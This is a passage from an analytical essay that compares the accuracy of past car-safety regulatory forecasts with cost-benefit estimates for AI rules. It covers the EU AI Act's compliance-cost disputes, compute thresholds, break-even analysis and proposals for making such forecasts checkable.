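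The 20 to 40 percent range that NHTSA used for airbag effectiveness did not include the figure Kahane later measured for unbelted drivers, but the margin of error already available from General Motors' early airbag cars, minus 70 to plus 46 percent, did. A range that wide would have been little help in deciding whether to issue the rule, but it accurately reflected what could be learned from crash records in 1984.

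### Which errors could better data have prevented?

Some of the errors could have been avoided without new data. The 1984 analysts could have used their own forecast of belt use under state laws in their main airbag forecast, and at least roughly estimated how many children airbags might kill. The department could have taken apart tire-pressure monitors already on sale before estimating their cost.

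Other errors would have taken time and money to avoid. General Motors and Ford, for example, abandoned a trial of 440,000 airbag cars in 1977. At the death rate of the earlier General Motors cars, about 52 front-seat occupants a year would have died in the trial cars, or some 210 over four years. If airbags' true effectiveness was 13 percent, the margin of error after four years would have been roughly 12 points either way, narrow enough to rule out the 30 percent at the middle of NHTSA's range. After one year it would have been about 24 points, too wide to settle the question. The buyers would also have been volunteers, so the results would have been subject to self-selection bias.

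The effect of the third brake light could be measured only after the light became common, because drivers first had to get used to it. Nobody could have known how cheap the airbag's microprocessor would become, although assuming that costs generally fall with experience would have moved estimates in the right direction. Analysts could not have predicted the 1974 energy crisis or the 2003 court ruling on tire-pressure monitors from their data.

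Nobody could observe a market without the rule, so more data would not have determined the baseline for stability control. NHTSA could still have published its forecast under two baselines, one based on carmakers' plans and the other on installation rates at the time.

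## What costs and benefits have been forecast for rules on AI models?

In 2021 the European Commission forecast that the European Union's AI Act would cost companies €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost for the same year at €10.9 billion. Both forecasts started from the same study, but they differ mainly because the Commission assumed that the strict rules would cover 5 to 15 percent of AI systems, while the think tank in effect applied them to all systems.

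Neither forecast covers the Act's rules on AI models, which legislators added later. An AI model is the trained program itself, such as the one behind a chatbot. Both forecasts are about AI systems, which are products that use a model for some purpose, such as sorting job applications. Nobody can check the forecasts yet, because the EU has postponed the rules they cover until December 2027 at the earliest.

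### How the Commission priced the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its impact assessment with the draft law in April 2021. The draft's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. The cost figures come from the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone conducted in late 2020.

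The analysts listed the tasks each requirement would create, such as filling in forms, checking data and holding meetings. They estimated the minutes each task would take and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. Then they added part of a data scientist's salary and the cost of purchases such as security tests. They did this for a hypothetical average system that cost €170,000 to develop.

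| Requirement | Cost per system | In the Commission's forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, companies must make their products work anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, the cost falls on the user |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The full €29,277 is 17 percent of the price of the average system. The Commission kept only the first three items, then subtracted about a third for work that companies would do even without a law. That left €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission gives this as 4 to 5 percent of the price, but it is closer to 3.5 to 4 percent.

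The total follows from a short formula:

Total cost = (spending on AI ÷ average price of a system) × high-risk share × cost per system

With €65 billion of spending in 2025, the EU would have about 382,000 new systems. If 5 to 15 percent were high-risk, the rules would cover 19,000 to 57,000 of them and cost €115 million to €401 million in total. The Commission rounded this to €100 million to €500 million.

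Every input was uncertain. One market research company's figures implied EU spending on AI of €66 billion in 2025, and another's implied €32 billion. The assumed average price of €170,000 per system matters as much, because the compliance cost per system is fixed. If the average price were half that, the same spending would buy twice as many systems and the total compliance cost would double. The study also describes its compliance costs as annual but counts them only in the year a system is bought. If they recurred for every system bought since 2022, when the study assumed the law would start, the 2025 total would be about two and a half times as high.

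The study's own total is higher than the Commission's. It assumed that 10 percent of systems were high-risk and made a smaller deduction for existing practice, which gave €347 million to €726 million. It then assumed that an outside body would check every high-risk system, at €16,800 to €23,000 each, which brought the total to €1.45 billion. The Commission's draft let most companies check their own systems, so part of the gap comes from assuming a different rule rather than from an error.

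### Costs the Commission left out

The Commission calls its figure a theoretical maximum because the method assumes companies start from nothing on each requirement. But the figure leaves out some costs that could be just as large. The Commission expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year overseeing a system where oversight was appropriate. For 19,000 to 57,000 systems with one user each, that would be roughly €100 million to €460 million a year. If a system had many customers, each of them could incur this cost.

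The draft also required makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. The study estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and certify its first product, then €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and including it would be "misleading". ITIF is the Washington think tank that the Center for Data Innovation belongs to.

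The staff's argument is reasonable for makers of medical devices or machinery, who usually need such procedures already. It is weaker for a young company selling recruitment software. Without the outside audits, which such a company could avoid, the study's figures range from €124,900 to €224,900 per company. If 1,000 companies had to start from scratch, they would spend €125 million to €225 million, about as much as the Commission's lower estimates for the whole law.

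These costs would burden small companies most, because about half of the set-up cost does not depend on company size. By the study's formula, a company with five employees would pay at least €113,000 in the first year, including outside audits. The average company with fewer than ten employees has a value added of €69,000 a year, according to the Commission's assessment.

The €32 hourly wage also looks too low. Most experts at a workshop on the study said it did not represent what AI specialists earn. Staff time makes up practically all of the €10,780, so doubling the wage would nearly double the total. The study did not estimate the cost of sales lost while a company waits for certification, and it called estimating the one-off costs for the whole EU economy "almost futile" before the requirements and tests were well defined.

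The European Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews its impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft of the AI Act assessment. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticized the Commission's analysis and commented on the Center for Data Innovation's much higher estimate.

### The €31 billion estimate

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the report, puts the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025.

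Mueller's total of €31 billion can be reproduced by taking 17.2 percent of €182 billion, the study's higher projection of EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025. This calculation treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that no company already does any of the required work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected to both assumptions. With CEPS's corrections, the study's figures for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth of Mueller's total. Counting only high-risk systems divides the total by ten, and allowing for existing practice divides it by a further 1.3.

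Before CEPS published its objections, Mueller had said that his figure took quality management systems into account. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, which gives €31 billion without them. He had better support for saying that the dispute depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk. His report treated more than a third of the economy's sectors, by value, as high-risk. CEPS answered that the draft covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. Even if 35 percent of all systems were high-risk, Mueller's method would give €11 billion over five years, not €31 billion.

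The 10 percent figure was also an assumption. According to the study, the real share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, disputed the figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), citing the draft's broad definition of high-risk systems and asking the Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment.

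| Forecast for 2025 | Cost per system | Share of systems covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | 5–15% | €100–500 million |
| Commission, with outside checks | Another €3,000–7,500 for some systems | 5–15% | €200–600 million |
| Study, meeting the requirements | About €18,600 | 10% | €347–726 million |
| Study, with outside checks | Another €16,800–23,000 | 10% | €1.45 billion |
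| Center for Data Innovation | 17% of spending | 100% | €10.9 billion |

The Center also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official called this false. The number seems to combine the study's highest set-up cost with a year's maintenance, which total €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. The Center applied it to businesses with up to 50 employees, for which the study gives €216,000 to €319,000. The claim was therefore at least 25 percent too high, although the study's figures would still be a heavy burden for these businesses.

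Industry estimates are still well above the official ones, as carmakers' estimates for airbags were. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece that still uses Mueller's total in its headline, cites a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. If certification is a one-off expense, this estimate is close to the study's figures for a company without a quality management system. If the full €300,000 is a yearly cost, it is about four times the study's €71,400.

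### The benefits

The Commission argued for the law's benefits mainly in words, by describing cases of harm. In one British case, a speech recognition system used to detect cheating in English exams reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. Such cases show that one faulty system can hurt thousands, but a benefit forecast also needs the number of people such systems harm in a year (the target population) and the share of the harm the rules would prevent (effectiveness), which the cases don't provide.

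The Commission also expected rules to increase people's trust in AI and give companies legal certainty, so that more companies would buy and build it. It acknowledged that compliance costs would have the opposite effect and wrote that the overall result would depend on the balance of the two, which it did not estimate. It cited a forecast that companies adopting AI quickly could gain about 122 percent in economic value by 2030, but that forecast was about the value of AI, not the effect of a law.

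One figure in the assessment looks like a benefit forecast. The European Parliament's research service suggested that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That estimate compares a common framework with separate national ones, so the gain depends on avoiding a patchwork of laws. The Commission, however, calculated its costs against a baseline with no national laws, so a ratio of the €294.9 billion to the €500 million would be meaningless.

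Among the critics, Mueller's report also left out the effects that ITIF calls unquantifiable, namely less investment in European AI start-ups, slower digitization and entrepreneurs moving abroad. If those effects are real, they could exceed the cost of paperwork. But nobody in this dispute estimated the prevented harm or the lost innovation, so the debate was mostly about paperwork costs, which were easiest to count.

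### Rules on models and compute thresholds

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's 2021 forecast therefore does not cover the duties that makers of these models have had since August 2025. Its method would also be hard to apply to them, because only a few companies make the largest models and a €170,000 average is almost no help in estimating the cost of testing one.

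For rules on models, the compute threshold is often the counterpart of the high-risk share. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, set its threshold at 10^26.

Forecasts of how many models will cross a compute threshold depend on estimates of training compute, because companies seldom publish the actual figures. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Forecasts based on those estimates would have overstated the number of Claude models above a 10^26 threshold.

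The error in cost would probably be smaller than the error in the number of models. Under SB 53, one model above the threshold is enough to make its developer subject to the law, and a company that must write a safety policy pays for it once, however many models it covers. Testing and reporting costs do rise with each new model. Anthropic's statement also does not establish how many Claude models exceed the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25.

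### Savings from the 2026 amendments

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act before most of it applied. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) forecast savings of about €297 million to €433 million. The proposal was part of a larger package on digital rules that could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The savings forecast was for the proposal, so it may not hold for the final text.

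The Commission did not write an impact assessment. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the Commission for calculating the savings but not the costs.

The largest saving it describes is €222.75 million a year from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. If the overall savings are also annual, this is half to three-quarters of the total. The duty was not among the five requirements priced in 2021, yet its estimated cost falls within the range that the Commission then forecast for the whole law. A forecast for a draft law can therefore miss a large cost that legislators add later. The estimated saving is also doubtful, because the proposal asked governments and the Commission to encourage AI training instead,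 and the Delors Centre thinks they could hardly do so without spending more.

Another change removed the duty to register for companies that judge their systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission expected this to save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,500 companies a year. The Delors Centre objects that authorities may have to spend more to find systems that companies have wrongly classified. The cost of three extra inspectors would probably cancel out the savings.

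In the proposal, the Commission also estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. In 2021 it had expected to need about ten people at EU level for coordination. The two figures cover different tasks, and national authorities should need fewer people as the Commission takes over some of their work. Still, the estimated costs to government changed as much as those to companies.

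The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules. Companies can postpone their spending, but those that had already prepared may have to adapt again, and any harm the rules would have prevented will continue in the meantime. The Delors Centre notes that the Commission did not assess the risk to individuals from waiting. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give Brussels more time.

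### What can be measured so far

The 2021 forecasts for 2025 were too high in one respect, because the high-risk rules did not apply that year. The study had assumed a 2022 start, but the EU published the Act only in July 2024. After the amendments, the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

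Any money spent so far on the high-risk rules has therefore gone to preparation. Costs to makers of general-purpose models could be measured sooner, since their duties began in August 2025, but the 2021 assessment contains no forecast to compare them with. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a rough idea of how such forecasts can turn out. A 2013 analysis cited in the study estimated that it would cost the average small or medium-sized company €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 40 percent of such companies had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, and 16 percent more than €50,000. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the forecast was for a yearly cost under a draft of the law, while the survey covered the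 first year under the final law, when spending is usually highest. Still, the comparison suggests that the tendency to overestimate costs, which reviewers found for pollution and workplace rules, may not hold for laws that mostly require paperwork and legal advice.

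## How should this record change forecasts for rules on AI models?

The car-safety record is a good reason to lower any forecast of how well an AI safeguard will work, because regulators' estimates from tests and expert judgment were mostly too high. It helps much less with estimating how often AI will cause serious harm, which is the bigger unknown. Regulators can partly avoid that problem by calculating how much harm a rule must prevent to be worth its cost. They can also design the rule so that someone can check the forecast later.

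| Error in the car forecasts | Does it carry over to AI rules? | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tests overstated the device's effect | Yes, and more so where people try to defeat the safeguard | Benefits too high |
| Analysts misjudged what makers would do without a rule | Yes, with poorer data | Benefits and total cost usually too high, but competition could reverse this |
| Analysts expected too many or too few deaths | Yes, with far larger errors | Either direction |
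| Analysts left out harm from the device itself | Yes | Benefits too high |
| Unit costs fell as production grew | Probably for automated testing, less for legal work and paperwork | Testing costs too high |
| Analysts left out maintenance | Yes, as repeated tests of new models | Costs too low |
| Critics compared early results with a forecast for the full fleet | Mostly not, because developers can update a hosted model for everyone at once | None |

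### Harms without a record

NHTSA could start its estimate for stability control from a count of 27,680 deaths in one year's crashes. Forecasters could do the same for some AI harms. Fraud, break-ins to computer networks and wrongly refused loans happen often enough to count, if someone collects the reports. Other harms, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, have little or no history.

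Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a lack of historical data hampers estimates of the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to measure even on a rough scale. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the more basic problem that many potential harms from the most advanced models have neither happened nor been imagined, whereas analysts in finance or public health know at least some of what can go wrong. It proposes that analysts systematically invent disaster scenarios, which would identify more possible harms but not show how likely each one is.

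The car case closest to AI is the 1984 airbag forecast, when the only crash records on airbags covered ten deaths. Even then, NHTSA knew how many people died in frontal crashes, and it projected front-seat deaths only about 20 percent above the previous year's level. An estimate of how often AI will cause a catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the car record doesn't show in which direction. A regulator who cuts every AI benefit forecast to a third, because airbags achieved only a third of theirs, would correct the wrong number if the main error was in the frequency of the harm.

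When records are missing, analysts ask experts. Ziosi and colleagues consider this sometimes necessary but say that researchers have hardly explored its limits for AI. The General Motors engineers who reviewed crash reports came closer to the airbag's measured effect than NHTSA did. That is a reason to publish several groups' estimates side by side, though one case doesn't show that people outside the regulator are more reliable.

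### Safeguards that age quickly

The measured effect of airbags on driver deaths barely changed in the 1990s, so one good estimate stayed useful for years. But AI developers replace their models within months, and each new model can behave differently under the same safeguard.

A safeguard can also fail on the model it was built for. Ziosi and colleagues say that "unlearning", which means training a model to lose a dangerous ability, works in most situations, but that determined users can bring the ability back with clever prompts or further training. They also cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The third brake light lost about half its effect in a few years merely because drivers got used to it. An AI safeguard could lose its effect faster, since some people are looking for ways around it.

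The share of AI that a rule covers may also shrink. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how, after one developer demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, giving more people a reason to acquire it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. An American rule might therefore cover nearly every model with a dangerous ability in its first year but only some of them two years later. The yearly benefit of an AI rule may peak early and then decline unless the regulator updates the rule, whereas in car forecasts the benefit grows with the share of the fleet equipped until it reaches its full size.

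The speed of change makes safeguards easier to evaluate and reverse. Stability control will take until about 2032 to reach 95 percent of registered vehicles, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user in a day. A check after one year would therefore be fair, whereas early critics of airbags were judging a device that few cars had. The developer can also withdraw a harmful safeguard in a day, while the forceful airbags of the early 1990s stayed on the road until owners scrapped the cars. This doesn't apply to models that people can download, because old copies remain in use.

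Instant deployment also removes the comparison that made the car measurements possible. NHTSA could estimate a device's effectiveness because cars with and without it shared the roads for years. If every user gets a safeguard on the same day, a later fall in harm could have many other causes.

### People who work around a rule

Drivers may take more risks in a safer car, but researchers never agreed on how much, and airbags and stability control saved lives anyway. A criminal blocked by one model has a much stronger reason to adapt than a driver does, and the easiest way is to try another model. Suppose a safeguard blocks 80 percent of attacks in tests. If half of the blocked attackers succeed with a model the rule doesn't cover, harm falls by 40 percent instead of 80.

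Forecasts for rules against misuse also need to separate the harm that AI adds from the harm people would do without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this to compare companies' risk limits. For each scenario, it estimates the harm without AI and the additional harm with AI, then uses indicators such as benchmark scores to judge how much a particular model increases that additional harm. If a group of thieves would steal $100 million a year without AI and $140 million with it, a rule on models can prevent at most $40 million. An analyst who used $140 million as the target population would overstate the possible benefit by a factor of 3.5.

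Some AI harms, however, are accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems keep producing, and counts the losses from them against the gains from AI. These recurring failures are the AI harms most like car crashes, so forecasts for rules against them should come closest to the accuracy of NHTSA's better estimates.

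### What developers would do anyway

For stability control, NHTSA could ask manufacturers for their production plans and later count the equipped cars. For AI, the corresponding voluntary measures are the published safety frameworks in which developers promise tests and precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. If a rule only requires what developers have already promised, most of its costs and benefits are attributable to voluntary action rather than to the rule.

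It is harder to measure whether AI companies keep their promises than to count parts installed on an assembly line. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply their thresholds very differently. Meta used them as triggers for withholding a model or stopping its development, while Anthropic and OpenAI tied theirs to successive levels of protection. Companies also often left out the safety margins called for in European guidance. By contrast, anyone with a test track could check whether a car met the 2016 braking pledge.

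Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap by testing models before and after a rule takes effect. Ziosi and colleagues say two problems with relying on them remain unsolved, namely how much access they need and how to keep them independent of the companies they examine. If evaluators' access grows when the rule takes effect, they may find more problems because they can see more.

The direction of the baseline error is less certain for AI than it was for cars. Buyers liked safety devices and carmakers kept adding them, so forecasts that ignored this trend overstated what a rule would add. AI developers could instead cut back on precautions as they compete, since Abiri argues that the race toward more general AI creates strong incentives to neglect safety. If so, a rule may mainly prevent companies from abandoning precautions they now take, and a forecast that assumed those precautions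 would continue without the rule would miss that benefit. Nobody has yet measured which tendency is stronger.

### What the rules will cost

Carmakers' cost estimates for airbags were about three times too high, and AI developers have the same reason to exaggerate. NHTSA guarded against inflated estimates with teardowns, in which equipment is taken apart to estimate what it costs to make. No one can take apart a compliance program that way, but a regulator could commission a few of the required tests from several evaluators and publish what it paid.

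Automated tests should get cheaper with repetition, as padding and airbags did. The costs of lawyers, managers and documentation may not fall in the same way, and the European experience with data protection rules suggests that forecasts of these costs can be too low. A developer may also have to repeat its tests for every new model. An analyst who counted the cost of testing only once per company would miss a recurring cost, as the 2001 analysis of tire-pressure monitors did when it left out replacement sensors.

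Safeguards can do harm too. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also turn away some vaccine researchers. The 1984 airbag analysts discussed the danger to children but subtracted nothing for it. AI forecasters would repeat that error if they mentioned wrongly refused requests but left them out of their estimates.

### Break-even analysis

When nobody can forecast a benefit, an analyst can turn the question around and calculate how much harm a rule has to prevent to cover its cost. RAND, the research organization, published a report in October 2025 that takes this approach to AI. It explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. For a single large harm, the formula is:

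Required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ size of the harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent an event that would do $10 billion of damage. It must cut the yearly probability of that event by $50 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.5 percentage points. The table compares a forecast with three possible outcomes:

| | Cut in yearly probability | Benefit a year | Cost a year | Net gain |
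|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 point | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| A third of the cut | 0.33 points | $33 million | $50 million | −$17 million |
| A third of the cut, half the cost | 0.33 points | $33 million | $25 million | $8 million |
| A third of the cut, double the cost | 0.33 points | $33 million | $100 million | −$67 million |

Past forecasts have been wrong by this much. Airbags saved less than half the lives forecast, several European environmental directives cost at most half what was forecast, and tire-pressure monitors cost nearly twice as much as forecast. Errors in benefits and costs can offset each other, as in the third row, but a regulator can't assume they will.

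The required cut is hard to judge without the starting probability. If the event has a 2 percent chance each year, the rule must remove a quarter of the risk to break even. At 1 percent it must remove half, and at 0.5 percent all of it. Below 0.5 percent, no rule at this cost can break even.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains when break-even analysis works. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead without knowing where in that range they fall. In the invented example, analysts who were confident that the cut would be between 0.6 and 5 points could approve the rule, because even the lowest benefit is $60 million. If they could only narrow the cut to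 between 0.1 and 5 points, the benefit would range from $10 million to $500 million, and the method would not show whether to approve the rule.

The calculation also shows why waiting for results will not test a forecast about rare events. If the yearly probability of an event is 2 percent, there is an 82 percent chance that ten years pass without it. If the rule halves the yearly probability, as forecast, that chance rises to 90 percent. Ten years without the event are therefore almost as likely if the rule does nothing as if it works as forecast. A regulator can check only parts of the forecast, such as how often a safeguard stops a test attack.

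The third brake light had to prevent so few collisions to break even that it paid for itself despite a bad forecast. Break-even analysis is most useful when the margin is that wide. The invented rule has a forecast benefit of only twice its cost, so an ordinary forecasting error is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

### Does cost-benefit analysis suit AI risk?

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis for AI point out that it can justify very large precautions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent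 is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1 percent probability is enough to justify "economically large and meaningful" action.

The 5 percent figure assumes that the money removes the whole risk, and Jones notes that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. If it removed a third, the justified amount would be under 2 percent of GDP. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how uncertain that effectiveness is. It models rules that slow AI development or push computing power toward safety research, and varies the productivity of that research from a tenth to twice its main estimate. A minimum requirement for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the productivity assumed. All of these figures come from a model, not from measured outcomes,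 so the true range could be wider.

Critics object that the method breaks down when the possible harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. The required cut in probability then falls to zero, so every rule passes, including rules that contradict each other. Jones avoids infinity by counting only people alive today, but the required cut is still tiny. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $50 million rule would break even if it cut the yearly probability of losing them all by one in 68 million. No one could tell whether a rule had done that or had raised the risk by the same amount.

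*Clear, Compelling Arguments* offers an alternative, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer would have to keep adding precautions until the next one was no longer reasonable. This avoids putting a number on extinction, but someone still has to judge whether each precaution reduces risk enough to be worth its cost. The car record suggests that test results mislead people when they make this judgment.

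Ziosi and colleagues raise a different objection, that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when analysts use them to compare very different risks. NHTSA's ranges also seemed more precise than they were, but mainly because the agency varied too few inputs, which analysts can correct. The problem of comparing unlike risks is harder to solve, because no teardown or crash record will show how to weigh a wrongful arrest against a stolen bank account.

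*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for precaution on legal grounds. It rejects the legal scholar John McGinnis's conclusion, based on costs and benefits, that there is "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential ...". It cites Sunstein's view that, when a catastrophe is possible and its probability unknown, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Regulators would choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin and would not have to prove first that the benefits exceed the costs.

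Sunstein himself is warier of strict precaution. He writes that eliminating AI's worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that earlier arguments for strict precaution against nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date. He suggests a rough comparison that needs no probabilities, weighing how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes against how much people give up by guarding against it.

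People who agree on the method still disagree about what to include, especially how to count lost innovation. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, wants agencies to estimate how AI rules affect competition, the entry of new companies and America's technological position. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such opportunity costs are a reason for states and cities to hold back. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where reviewers found generally small effects on competitiveness. Whether that holds for AI is unknown. If rivals catch up as quickly as he says, a country that regulates gives up only a short lead, but its rule also keeps a dangerous ability scarce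 for only a short time.

Livermore (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that cost-benefit analysis is routine for car safety but mostly absent for catastrophic risk. He attributes its absence mainly to procedure rather than to any flaw in the method. An essay from LawAI, which also published his paper, discusses an amendment to the White House manual, Circular A-4, that tells agencies to apply quantified analysis to catastrophic risks, though a competing school prefers the precautionary principle. For recurring AI harms, I see only obstacles that NHTSA also faced in some form.

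For harms without precedent, the analysis can show what someone would have to believe to support a rule, but not whether that belief is true.

### Making a forecast checkable

A forecast for an AI rule should describe what developers would do without the rule, and date that description. A regulator could archive every safety framework in force on the day it proposes the rule, then publish one forecast that assumes the frameworks stay the same and another that assumes they improve or lapse. In 2007, comparing forecasts this way would have shown that the choice of baseline could more than double the number of lives credited to the stability control rule.

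Forecast ranges should vary all the uncertain inputs together. In 1984 NHTSA could have combined its forecast of up to 70 percent belt use with its lowest estimate of air bag effectiveness for unbelted people, 20 percent, and the implied 9 percent for belted people. The result would have been about 2,400 lives saved a year, roughly half the lowest figure it published and within the range that later measurements imply.

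Incident reports would show harms that a forecast missed. NHTSA's investigators traced the children's deaths to airbags only after the bags were in millions of cars. A rule requiring reports of every death in a low-speed crash where an airbag inflated might have revealed the pattern sooner.

Most AI incident reporting is still voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues describe two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Their records are hard to combine, and no company has to join either one. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, however, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on one definition and that its scope is legally uncertain, so regulators may hear of fewer incidents than the law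 intended. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest well-structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers as improvements that governments could make soon.

Incident reports alone do not give a rate. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, but only someone with usage figures can see that. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some general usage statistics, but most developers disclose little. Reporting should also begin before the rule it will test takes effect. Otherwise recorded incidents will jump when the duty to report starts, and the rule will appear to have caused harm.

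Staggered deadlines can restore the comparison group that is lost when a safeguard reaches all users at once. The regulator might require a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of a developer's users three months before the rest. If NHTSA had randomly assigned the deadlines for tire-pressure monitors, researchers could have separated the monitors' effect from that of other safety features carmakers added in the same redesigns. Staggering by company would work less well for AI, because only a few companies make the largest models. If the danger is severe, delaying protection for the second group may not be justified.

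The forecast should also name the outcome that will count as success, in measurable units. NHTSA's forecast for the third brake light was right about damage and badly wrong about effectiveness, so anyone allowed to pick the measure afterward could have called it either excellent or terrible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, lets developers express a risk either as a range of probabilities and damage in euros or as a label such as "moderate", which nobody can prove wrong.

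Even a numerical measure needs to be chosen with care. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a limit on the chance of catastrophe in any one month. In its scenario, a developer could respect the limit every month until the deadline and still run a cumulative risk of up to 77.2 percent. For comparison, a steady risk of about 2.5 percent a month adds up to that much over five years. People care about the total risk over the whole period, so a limit on that total would be a better measure.

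Scheduled reviews show when a rule's effect fades. Without NHTSA's repeated evaluations of the third brake light, an early estimate that was about twice the lasting effect might never have been corrected. AI rules need reviews much more often than car rules do, with new tests on the models in use at the time. The EU plans to evaluate its AI Act in 2029, several generations of models after the first requirements took effect.

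ICLE would go further and have AI rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. Expiry forces a review, but if lawmakers are too busy or divided to renew a rule that works, it ends anyway. Expiry also gives companies a reason to wait. In the dispute over automatic braking, carmakers that doubted the deadline had less reason to invest in meeting it. A fixed review date, with the evidence published whether or not the rule changes, would test the forecast without encouraging companies to wait.
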